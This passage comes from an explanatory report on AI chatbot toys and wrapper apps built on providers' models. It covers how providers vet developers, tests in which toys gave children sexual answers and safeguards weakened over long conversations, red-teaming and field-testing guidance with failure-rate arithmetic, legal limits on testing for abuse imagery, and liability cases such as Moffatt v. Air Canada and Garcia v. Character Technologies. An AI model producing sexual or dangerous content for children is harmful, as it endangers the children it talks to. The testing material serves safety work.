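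PIRG tested only a demonstration, not a toy sold to thousands of families, so nobody knows whether a provider would have intervened as traffic grew. Providers may also have changed their sign-up forms since March. Quick sign-up benefits the great majority of developers, whose products children will never use. But asking one question about children would add only seconds, so convenience is a weak reason to leave it out.

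OpenAI replied that minors deserve strong protections, that its policies bind every developer, and that it acts against developers it finds breaking them. It also said it runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to help keep its services from harming minors. These measures all take effect after a developer signs up, and OpenAI did not explain why it had not asked PIRG what it was building.

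Calls for providers to look beyond their own chatbots predate these toys. In 2024, the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, argued that responsible practice has to extend to every level at which companies develop and deploy AI, including products that use a model through an API. This was then largely a call for rules, and providers now have many. They have written policies on minors, Anthropic says it will audit organisations that build products for minors, and OpenAI has required resellers and gateways to get its approval since November 2026. PIRG's test suggests that checking has lagged well behind these rules.

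### Age limits for chatbots but not for toys

OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic requires users to be 18. But a toy maker could put OpenAI's technology into a bear for a much younger child. OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, which is hard to reconcile with the sale of such toys. It may have meant that a child talking to a toy is the toy maker's user rather than OpenAI's.

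There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently. A general chatbot has to serve lawyers and novelists as well as teenagers, whereas a toy maker can restrict its product to stories and animal facts, filter every answer and let parents read the transcripts. A provider that banned all children's products might also push toy makers towards open-weight models, which nobody monitors. But this case holds only if the toy maker adds the safeguards. Cross objects that providers hand the job to companies they have not vetted and do not follow up, and the evidence from Kumma makes this a strong objection.

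Google is stricter and forbids developers to use its AI in products meant for minors. PIRG nevertheless found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models. Some of those claims may be false, since a famous model's name helps to sell a toy. Google also seems to have made at least one exception. Murray and colleagues found a Google case study that appeared to imply that Gemini helps provide the safeguards in Miko's products. A large customer may have negotiated different terms, and using a model to check answers is safer than using it to write them. But a parent who read only the general rule would have concluded that no toy used Google's AI.

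OpenAI seems to be more careful when it deals directly with a big partner. It announced a partnership with the toy company Mattel in 2025, and OPB reported that the first products would focus on families and older customers, excluding children under 13. FoloToy and other small toy makers were already selling to younger children.

Politicians have noticed the contradiction but have aimed much of their criticism at toy makers. In March 2026, senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were marketing unsuitable AI toys to parents. *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026), which announced the request, cites OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT is not for children under 13.

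### What monitoring can and cannot detect

Providers receive the text of every request that goes through their servers, so they can run classifiers on it. This works best for content that is unacceptable whoever the user is, such as the sexualisation of children. Kumma's answers were harder to catch because OpenAI has no general ban on sexual content for adults, and much of what the bear produced could have passed as a frank answer to an adult. To identify such an answer as a violation, a classifier has to detect that the listener is a child.

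The system prompt will often show that a product is meant for small children, so the provider could search for instructions to talk to them and apply stricter limits to those accounts. A toy's opening line would also help identify it, for example if the toy introduces itself as a child's best friend.

For text, OpenAI also offers developers tools for detecting harmful content. PIRG could not establish whether developers have to use them. FoloToy had chosen its own system instead, and its bear, which ran on OpenAI's model, was the most explicit of the toys PIRG tested that November. There is no public sign that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the bear before PIRG did. The monitoring may have flagged some conversations without anyone acting on them, or FoloToy's traffic may have been too small to stand out.

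As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider uses a classifier to search for children's toys among a million developer accounts, 1,000 of which belong to toys. The classifier checks the system prompts, correctly flags 90% of the toys and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Children's toys | 1,000 | 900 |
| Everything else | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

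Only about one flagged account in twelve would be for a toy, so the provider could not suspend accounts based on the flag alone, and an employee would have to review each one. At ten minutes per account, this would take about 1,800 hours, a little less than one full-time employee works in a year. A company the size of OpenAI or Google can afford that. A sign-up question would shorten the list further, though a toy maker could lie in its answer and hide the toy's purpose in its prompts.

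Providers could also buy and test toys advertised as running on their models. PIRG found more than two dozen toys whose sellers advertised that they ran on leading AI models. The toys cost roughly $100 each, so a provider could buy all of them for about $2,500, test them and tell the public which claims are true. Parents currently have little information beyond those claims. In *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, the child advocacy group Fairplay, PIRG and their co-signatories complain that companies do not make clear which models their toys use, how they tested them or what safeguards they added.

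### How a suspended product can return

A suspension works only if the provider can identify the account that serves the product and keep its owner from coming back. Identity and payment checks make it harder to open a new account under another name, but they won't stop an owner who uses a relative's card or a newly registered business. The provider might do better to look for the old product, for instance by comparing the new account's system prompt with the suspended one's.

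If the toy maker buys access through a reseller, the provider may see only the reseller's account, which could carry hundreds of harmless apps. Suspending that account would cut off those apps too. OpenAI could use its new approval rule to make resellers identify their customers and remove a bad one, but it is too early to know whether it does.

The developer of an open-weight model can't suspend a company that builds on it, because there is no account to close. The developer could publish a safer version, but it can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded. Only someone with power over the product, such as the toy maker, a shop or a public authority, can stop it.

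Suspending a toy maker's account also affects families who did nothing wrong. Toys they have already bought may stop talking unless the company switches to another model, which may be less safe. A provider therefore has some reason to give the company a warning and a deadline for repairs when the fault is minor, but any delay is much harder to justify when a toy is describing sexual practices to children.

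Large customers get a different procedure. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had acquired. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company typically relies on custom contracts with large partners to ensure they comply with its terms and provide for safety at scale. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would comply, because it believed Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It proposed to end access on 12 November, giving the longest notice its contract provided for. In early December, Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reported that the two sides had reached a deal and OpenAI had dropped the plan.

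The Cursor dispute shows that OpenAI can investigate who owns a customer, study that owner's record and negotiate safeguards when it thinks the stakes are high enough, although Cursor is a tool for programmers and the dispute was not about harmful output. OpenAI apparently did not think the stakes were high enough with a small toy maker, even though the users were children.

### November 2026: toys nobody could trace

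Investigators sometimes cannot find the company to suspend. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test of a £75 plush toy called Doubao, which a website sold in Britain as My Baby Bunny for children as young as three. When a BBC Wales reporter asked the toy what a word meant, it seemed to mishear her and replied as if she were about to harm herself, telling her to call the emergency services and move away from anything dangerous. It apologised when she pointed out that she had not mentioned self-harm.

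This answer was not sexual and gave no dangerous advice. It might have been right for an adult in crisis, but a three-year-old would probably have found it baffling or frightening. It looks like a safeguard for adults that was triggered in a child's toy, but only the maker or its suppliers could confirm that. The BBC could not find the maker, despite asking the website that had sold the toy, people in the industry and companies it thought might have made it. Doubao is also the name of a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, but the toy's name does not prove which model it runs on.

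The BBC also tested Curio's Grem, which steered sensitive questions towards adults. Curio could answer the BBC's questions about its toy. The BBC found no such company behind the other toy, so a parent with a complaint would have had only the website to turn to.

The next day, Byline Times reported on a different plush bunny, from the brand Luocute. Mortimer (2026) wrote in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that campaigners had found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. Some makers may have tested their toys without publishing the results, so the toys are not necessarily unsafe. The campaign group Alliance 4 Children tested the Luocute bunny by having an adult speak to it as a young child would. It gave sexual answers, including one suggesting that a child could consent to sexual touching.

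Alliance 4 Children tested a plush bunny that the Guardian described as connected to ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026). Amazon took the bunny down, but the group said it returned about 48 hours later under a different retailer. Amazon then removed the second listing. Model providers face the same difficulty when a banned developer returns with the same product under a new account. Mortimer's *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (2026) reported that by 27 November, 52 members of the British parliament had asked the government to stop sales of AI chatbot toys to children until the toys were proved safe.

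PIRG's new American tests covered seven toys. Alilo's bunny and a $120 panda from GoLabs gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. Their safeguards weakened as the conversations went on, as Kumma's had a year earlier. Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that this time Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys PIRG flagged.

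Amazon then went further. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported on 3 December that the company had removed children's AI toys made by at least eight brands, according to Fairplay. Amazon said that brands selling AI toys must get its approval in advance and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. PIRG had found roughly this kind of check missing at most model providers. A shop's check has a big advantage over a provider's because the shop can refuse a toy without knowing which model is inside, whether the maker used a reseller, a new account or an open-weight model.

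The removals were broad enough to include Miko and Curio, whose toys had done much better than Kumma in PIRG's 2025 tests. Fairplay's Rachel Franz said that Amazon had still missed a few AI toys and that it was unclear how the company would decide which to approve. Amazon's rule also covers only its own store, and FoloToy was selling Kumma from its own website when PIRG bought the bear in 2025.

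## What testing is expected before launch?

Under guidance from governments and industry, an app owner should test its whole product before launch, even if another company built the model. Very little of this guidance is legally binding. An app owner that follows it can find common faults with fairly little testing, but a few hundred tests without a failure provide almost no evidence about whether the app has a fault that affects one user in several thousand.

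### What the guidance asks for

The best-known American guidance is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework is voluntary and adapts NIST's general advice on AI risk to generative AI. Its 12 risks include dangerous content and obscene or abusive content, as well as untraceable components from other companies and poor vetting of suppliers. An app owner that doesn't know whose model it is using therefore has a risk to address even before anyone sees a harmful image.

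NIST is concerned that current tests before launch may be inadequate, unsystematic or unlike the setting in which people will use the product, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024). A model's high score on a standard safety test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a lottery promotion.

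The lottery would learn more from two kinds of test that NIST describes. In red-teaming, people try to make the product fail. In field testing, people use it under conditions like those after launch, and if enough people take part, the results can show how often problems occur. An app owner needs both, because a red team may find a harmful picture without learning whether one visitor in 50 or one in 50,000 would get it.

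NIST had not revised this guidance by early 2026, according to *NIST AI 600-1* on the website AI Era. In March 2026, NIST published a separate report on gaps in monitoring AI after deployment.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free advice on software security, divides the testing into four areas in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025): the model, the way a developer has built it into an app, the surrounding infrastructure, and the product's behaviour in use. The model provider can do most of the first, but only the integrator and the app owner can do the rest for a particular promotion. Ofcom, the British media regulator, similarly notes in *Red Teaming for Gen AI Harms* that either a model's developer or a company deploying it can lead the exercise, once or repeatedly.

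Model providers give their customers much the same advice. OpenAI's safety guide for developers recommends testing the app with both typical requests and attempts to break it. It also recommends giving users an easy way to report problems and having a person read the reports. Google's safety guidance for developers who use Gemini asks them to consider their app's risks, test for them and monitor the app after launch.

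None of these documents is a law. American toy safety law does require an approved laboratory to test children's toys before sale, but for different hazards, such as small parts and lead. A talking bear that tells a child where to find matches could still pass all of these tests.

A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives NIST's advice some legal weight. A company accused of breaking the law can defend itself by showing that it found the violation through red-teaming, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's guidance. But the law mostly forbids intentional misuse, so this defence would rarely matter to a lottery whose app produced one bad picture by accident.

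British rules have gaps even for the most powerful models. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report on those models by the British members of parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists safety evidence before release among the things missing.

| | What an app owner should do before launch | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Vet suppliers, red-team the product and test it under realistic conditions | Voluntary |
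| OWASP | Test the model, the app, the infrastructure and behaviour in use | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's and Google's developer guides | Test for the app's own risks and collect reports from users | Advice, though the providers' usage policies bind customers by contract |
| US toy safety rules | Have an approved laboratory test for physical hazards | Required for children's toys |

### A test that a non-expert could commission

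An app owner can order a good test without understanding how the model works. The owner should first list the harms it can foresee, with help from people who know the audience. For a holiday promotion, the list would include nudity, sexual poses and injuries. For a toy, it would include adult subjects, household dangers and bad responses to a child who says something worrying.

Each item needs a rule that two people would apply the same way. Washington's Lottery's rule that people be fully clothed was a reasonable start, but a tester would still need to know whether a swimsuit on a beach breaks it. The owner should decide such cases in advance, because a team with a launch date may find reasons to accept a bad picture once one appears.

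The tester should then test the finished product through the same web page or toy that the public will get, with the final system prompt and filter settings. A model and a filter that each passed their own tests may still fail together because of the interactions Neumann and Singh describe. A test of the whole product shows what went wrong but not why. To help the integrator find the cause, the tester should record the model version, the settings and any filter decision for each attempt.

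If an app accepts photographs, the test photos should show people as varied as the public. Adult volunteers who have agreed in writing to the tests could include women and men of different ages, skin colours and body sizes, some in religious dress and some in wheelchairs. The framing should also vary, from a face that fills the picture to a waist-length portrait. The tester should make extra attempts with women's photos and tightly cropped ones, since image models have tended to undress women and have to fill in whatever the crop leaves out. Each photo should also be submitted many times, because the model produces a different picture each time.

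A toy or chatbot needs test conversations at least as long as real ones. Kumma and Alilo's bunny might both have passed a five-minute scripted test. The tester can talk about dinosaurs for a while, raise a risky subject, return to dinosaurs, and raise the subject again half an hour later without restarting the toy. Some tests should include a television playing and words pronounced as a small child would say them. Adults can do all of this testing. In a press release from Fairplay, PIRG's R.J. Cross said that toy companies could have "easily spotted" many of the faults her group found if they had looked harder.

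The tester should also recruit two groups of users, one to use the product as the public would, with only the instructions on the page, and one to try to make it produce harmful outputs. Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming*, a newsletter's summary of the OWASP guide, says testers should take the viewpoint of affected users as well as attackers. NIST adds that a red team should know the setting, so a toy maker might hire a nursery teacher as well as a security specialist. The tester should report the two groups' results separately. If an ordinary visitor gets a sexual picture on her second try, that is a reason to cancel the launch, but if a specialist took all afternoon to get one, the product may only need a tighter filter.

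After any change to the model, the system prompt or the filters, the tester should repeat the whole exercise. A small weekly run can catch large unannounced changes. If an update causes one picture in 50 to fail, 100 test pictures will include at least one failure about 87% of the time. If it causes one in 5,000 to fail, 100 pictures will include a failure only 2% of the time.

Finally, the app owner should name a person who can take the app offline at any hour, and should decide beforehand which complaints are serious enough to require it. Visitors need a button next to the picture that sends their complaint along with the picture and its technical record. The tester can check all this by sending a test complaint on a Saturday night and timing how long the app takes to go offline.

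The integrator should not be the only tester, because it has a fee and a deadline at stake. Any tester may need the model provider's permission to run adversarial tests.

### What a clean result proves

If a tester generates *n* pictures and none is bad, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate is *p* and each picture is an independent trial, the chance of getting no bad pictures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, and smaller when *p* is higher.

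| Test pictures, none of them bad | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad pictures this would mean in a campaign of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

After a test of 3,000 pictures with no bad ones, the true rate of bad pictures may be zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate high enough to give ten visitors a bad picture.

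The same arithmetic shows why the public often finds faults that testers missed. If the true failure rate is 1 in 5,000, a test of 300 pictures has about a 6% chance of finding a failure, and a test of 3,000 has about a 45% chance. Once the public has made 5,000 pictures, the chance that at least one visitor has received a bad one is about 63%.

Larger tests can be affordable. At 5 cents a picture, 30,000 pictures cost $1,500, and one person spending five seconds on each would need about 42 hours to review them. That is a modest expense for a campaign with an $80,000 agency fee, like the one in the earlier worked example. The reviewer's attention would wander, so a second person should recheck a sample.

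Choosing the right test photos can help even more than adding more of them. Suppose the fault occurs only with tightly cropped photos of people with bare shoulders, which make up 2% of uploads, and that one in 100 of those photos produces a bad picture. The overall rate is then 1 in 5,000, so a test of 300 typical photos would probably miss the fault. A test of 300 photos of the risky kind would reveal it about 95% of the time. The risky photos are therefore worth testing separately, though their failure rate will overstate the risk to the average visitor.

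The rule also assumes that the test pictures are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand pictures made from the same 30 faces provide much less information than 30,000 made from different faces, because a fault may depend on the face.

A team can also fool itself by repeating a small test until it passes. If one picture in 300 is bad, a test of 300 pictures will show no bad ones about 37% of the time. If the team runs that test three times without fixing anything, it has about a 75% chance of at least one clean result. Every failure therefore has to stay in the report, and the count of clean pictures has to start over after a fix.

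Conversations are much harder to test in large numbers. Three hundred half-hour conversations take 150 hours, and even if none goes wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 100. If 10,000 families each had one conversation a day with a toy, they would have 300,000 in a month, and at that rate 3,000 would go wrong. NIST notes that testing led by AI can cost less than testing by people alone. A toy maker could have a second AI system play the child for thousands of conversations, but it may not say the odd things that a real child does.

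### Filters and people who check the output

Testing can't rule out rare faults, so the app needs a way to catch them after launch. Suppose the model produces one bad picture in 1,000 and a filter catches 90% of the bad ones. In a campaign of 10,000 pictures, the model would make about ten bad ones, and about one would reach a visitor. A second filter could help only if it catches bad pictures that the first one misses, and two filters trained on similar examples may make the same mistakes.

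The tester should count the blocked pictures as well as the ones that get through. With the figures above, the model would produce at least one bad picture in about 95% of tests of 3,000 pictures, but a tester who saw only what the filter let through would see nothing wrong in about 74% of them. By counting the blocked pictures, the tester would learn much sooner that the model has a problem and that the campaign depends heavily on its filter.

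If a stricter filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pictures, about 100 of the 10,000 visitors will get an error message instead of a picture. The app owner, not the integrator, should decide whether the extra protection justifies those errors.

Someone could also check every picture before the visitor sees it. At five seconds each, 10,000 pictures would take about 14 hours, which is feasible if the lottery emails the results the next day. To keep most pictures instant, the lottery could instead use a very strict filter to hold back the most doubtful 2%, or 200 pictures, which a person could check in about 17 minutes. The lottery would have to tell visitors that staff may see their photos, and any bad picture the filter missed would still get through.

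An employee cannot approve each of a toy's answers before the child hears it, because the child will not wait. The toy maker can read a sample of transcripts with the parents' permission, but that only detects harm after it has happened. The toy maker therefore has a stronger reason than the lottery to limit what its product can say.

### Testing for sexual images of children

The most serious picture a photo app could produce is a sexual image of a child, but testers generally can't lawfully check for this by trying to make one. In Britain, making or possessing such images is a crime even when they are AI-generated. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that developers and child protection groups have therefore had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods. *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF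 welcomes new rules* (2025), from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, warned that someone testing a product could commit an offence by inadvertently creating a criminal image.

An app owner should test only with photos of adults who clearly look like adults. If the app undresses any of them, the owner should assume it could do the same to a child and should not launch it. If the app is supposed to reject photos of children, the owner can test that check with the image generator disconnected. The owner can also ask the model provider what evidence it has about its own safeguards. Before testing begins, the owner should arrange legal advice and a reporting procedure.

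American law creates a similar problem. Federal law covers altered pictures of real children and images realistic enough to pass for photographs of a child in a sexual act. It gives a defence to someone who possessed fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That may help a tester who comes across one image by accident, but it doesn't protect a company that deliberately tests how often its model produces them.

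Researchers can sometimes avoid possessing the images. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University searched for known abuse material in LAION-5B, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. He relied largely on digital fingerprints of known images and found more than 3,200 suspected items, about 1,000 of which outside child protection specialists confirmed. This method works well for checking training data, but it can't identify newly generated pictures because their fingerprints aren't on file.

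Riana Pfefferkorn, also at Stanford, argued in January 2026 that fear of prosecution discourages American companies from testing their models properly. She wanted Congress to create a safe harbour, a rule protecting companies that test in good faith. Congress had not passed one by then.

Britain has chosen to authorise particular testers. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced that ministers would be able to approve AI developers and charities as testers, and that experts would help design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. Parliament then passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 allows a minister to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The regulations may also attach conditions and fees to an authorisation.

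That section came into force on 29 June 2026, but a tester has no defence under it without both the regulations and an authorisation. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) shows that the regulations also need Parliament's approval. Until all of that is in place, the ordinary criminal law applies to a company that tries to generate the images.

Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the scheme would extend to other illegal images, specifically extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. A holiday promotion can largely avoid the legal problem with adult images by using volunteers who have agreed to the tests.

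AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, so a lottery's advertising agency is unlikely to be among them. The agency would have to rely on tests of the underlying model by the provider or a charity, which may not cover its own changes to the system prompt or filters. AISI warns that checks on the base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse. The scheme permits tests but does not require them. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

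### When the app owner is a public body

US federal agencies have firmer testing duties than most private app owners, but those duties depend on what an agency does with the AI. Under M-25-21, a memo the White House's budget office issued in April 2025, agencies must test "high-impact" AI before they deploy it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model must still test it another way, for example by sending it requests and studying the answers.

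The memo's definition of high-impact AI leaves out many consumer apps. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. A program that helps decide who receives a disability benefit would probably qualify, but a chatbot that answers questions about dinner probably would not, even if a parent relied on its answer. A holiday picture would be even less likely to qualify.

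M-25-22 covers contracts, including who may use the government's data and how an agency can monitor what it has bought. A third memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires agencies to ask for truthfulness and political neutrality when they buy large language models, the kind behind most chatbots. It also directs them to obtain information about the model and a way for users to send feedback. These measures could help an agency notice harmful output, but the memo does not require testing for sexual or dangerous answers.

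The purchasing rules may not cover free public tools, because the agency may not have bought anything. M-25-21 can still apply, since it covers the use of AI regardless of cost. It's unclear whether it covers a plain link to a chatbot, like the one on realfood.gov, because the visitor uses the chatbot and the agency may not. Even if the link counted as agency use, the testing duty would apply only if the chatbot were high-impact.

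An older budget office memo, from 2010, is more relevant to the link. In it, the office told agencies to warn visitors when a link leads to a non-government site with different privacy policies. It also told them to examine a third party's privacy policy before using its website or app to engage with the public. The office did not ask them to check whether the other site's content was safe or accurate.

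State rules often focus on purchases or disclosure. California requires state departments to assess the risks of generative AI before buying it, and asks bidders to disclose when their products include it. Since 2025, its agencies have also had to label AI-generated communications about government services and benefits and tell people how to reach a human employee. The labelling rule can apply to a free tool because it depends on how the agency communicates, but it does not require testing. Texas requires its agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system.

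Washington's governor signed an order on generative AI in January 2024, about two months before the lottery's promotion opened. The order gave the state's technology agency roughly a year to develop guidelines, including for purchasing, so the guidelines came too late for that launch. Some state lotteries also buy under their own rules and may have to write a testing requirement into their contracts.

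## Whom can an injured person hold liable in the United States and Canada?

An injured person in the United States or Canada can sue the app owner, the integrator, the model provider or all of them. Suing the app owner is usually simplest, because the owner's name is on the product and the claimant doesn't have to find out who built the model. Claims against model providers are far less certain. In 2025 an American court let a claim proceed against the alleged supplier of a chatbot's underlying technology, but the parties settled before trial. None of the cases below has ended in a judgment requiring a provider to pay damages for the output of another company's app.

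### Claims against the app owner

The best-known decision against an app owner concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two tickets on that basis, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after the trip. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct policy.

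Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. A business is liable for this if it owes the customer a duty of care and carelessly gives wrong information, and the customer loses money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

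Moffatt won only 650.88 Canadian dollars for the difference in fares, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers did not need any to decide the case. This helps anyone harmed by a wrapper app, because under the same reasoning an app owner could not escape liability by pointing to its supplier. The conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have used older technology, but the reasoning does not depend on the technology used.

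Moffatt's win has limits as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision and that judges do not have to follow it. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms without producing a copy, and it offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. A person who gets a humiliating picture would need a different legal claim, because she has not lost money by relying on a false statement.

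Regulators have also pursued an app owner whose AI suppliers were publicly known. Snap's chatbot My AI ran on OpenAI's technology and later also on Google's. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) referred a complaint about My AI's alleged risks to young users to the Department of Justice. The FTC did not publish the complaint, and Andrew Ferguson, who became its chairman days later, opposed the referral. The department had not brought a public case by the end of 2025. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over My AI's advice to teenagers. Britain's data protection regulator had closed its inquiry in May 2024, after Snap carried out a fuller risk assessment.

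The FTC and Utah both targeted Snap rather than the companies whose models it used. A regulator has good reason to target Snap, because Snap decided to put a chatbot in front of teenagers and can change it. Choosing whom to target is even easier when one company runs both the model and the app. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight state lawsuits of this kind over OpenAI's own ChatGPT.

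### Legal routes to the model provider

A claimant can sue the provider for negligence. She must show that the provider owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that the failure caused an injury that the law compensates. A provider that kept supplying a toy maker after learning that its bear talked to children about sex would be an obvious defendant. A provider that did not know the toy existed could argue that it was not careless, though the claimant might reply that it should have asked.

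A design defect claim concerns the product more than the company's behaviour. In many American states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The holiday promotion had a cheap alternative in placing each face on a ready-made, clothed figure. In other states, the claimant can win by showing that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Canada's common-law provinces have no equivalent strict liability for defective products, so a claimant there usually has to prove negligence or rely on a contract of sale.

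Because the provider did not make the finished app, an American claimant would also use the rule on component manufacturers, which make parts for someone else's product. A component manufacturer is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it was substantially involved in building the component into the product, and the combination made the product defective and caused the harm.

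A provider could argue that its model is a general-purpose material, like sheet steel, and had nothing wrong with it until a customer used it for the wrong job. This defence is fairly strong for a toy that tells a child where to find matches, because the model should give an adult that answer. It is much weaker for an image model that undresses women in the ordinary selfies they upload, because hardly any customer would want that.

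An injured person would struggle to prove that a provider helped build an app if the provider sells access through an online form. PIRG's researchers built their imitation toys in less than 15 minutes each without needing the providers' engineers. A provider that helps a large customer design its product is more exposed under this part of the rule than one that never asks what its customers are making. The rule therefore gives providers an unfortunate reason not to help or ask questions, although a jury might treat that as negligence.

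### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An American court applied the component rule to a chatbot in May 2025. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations, some of them sexual, with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was ruling on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true and decide only whether they would support a claim.

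Character.AI differed from a simple wrapper app because it ran on its own company's model. Its founders had worked on a language model called LaMDA at Google, then left in 2021 and formed the company, which Google later provided with cloud computing. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model and rehired the founders. Google was therefore paying the app's owner for a model, whereas a wrapper app's owner pays the model provider.

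Garcia therefore had to explain what component Google had supplied. Conway held that it would not be enough for Character.AI to use technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had invented and first built the underlying model. Conway accepted this as an allegation that Google had supplied a component.

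To show that Google helped put the product together, Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips Google provided through its cloud service. Conway contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed seats with the carmaker Saturn. The judge in that case found that collaborating on the design was not substantial participation in building the seats into the cars. Conway considered Google's alleged involvement deeper and let the claim proceed.

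Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had studied the dangers of LaMDA and that the company had declined to release it to the public. Conway distinguished the case from *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about terrorist content, because Twitter had offered its services to everyone, while she understood Google's to be tailored to Character's needs.

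Providers give most API customers a standard service, so they could compare themselves to Twitter. But a provider's position would weaken once someone told it about a specific dangerous product. After PIRG published its findings, OpenAI could hardly have claimed not to know about Kumma, which may be one reason it suspended FoloToy so quickly.

Other parts of the order matter to app owners as well as providers. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Conway ruled that it was a product where Garcia's complaints concerned the app's design, such as the lack of age checks or of a way to exclude indecent content, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions in the conversations.

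That distinction will be hard to apply to dangerous advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide, because product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. A toy maker could argue that its bear's advice about matches is also just information. The parents would have a stronger case arguing that the bear had no filter for household dangers. The bear is clearly a product, and Florida law lets foreseeable bystanders sue over defective products, so a visiting friend of the child who owns it might also have a claim.

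The defendants also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Conway allowed them to assert their users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. On negligence, she found that, on the alleged facts, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk, so they owed a duty to reduce it. She rejected only one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

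Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that Google strongly disagreed and said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that a company could be liable for supplying the infrastructure behind such an app. The ruling was a win for Garcia, but it depends heavily on unusual facts. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes a complex relationship in which Google developed the technology, let it go and then brought part of it back. Few lotteries or toy makers have a similar history with their model provider.

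In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle. The companies also settled with families in several other states, and the parties did not disclose the terms. So a jury never decided whether Google had supplied a defective component, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find her order persuasive but do not have to follow it.

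### The Tennessee suit and the question of which model

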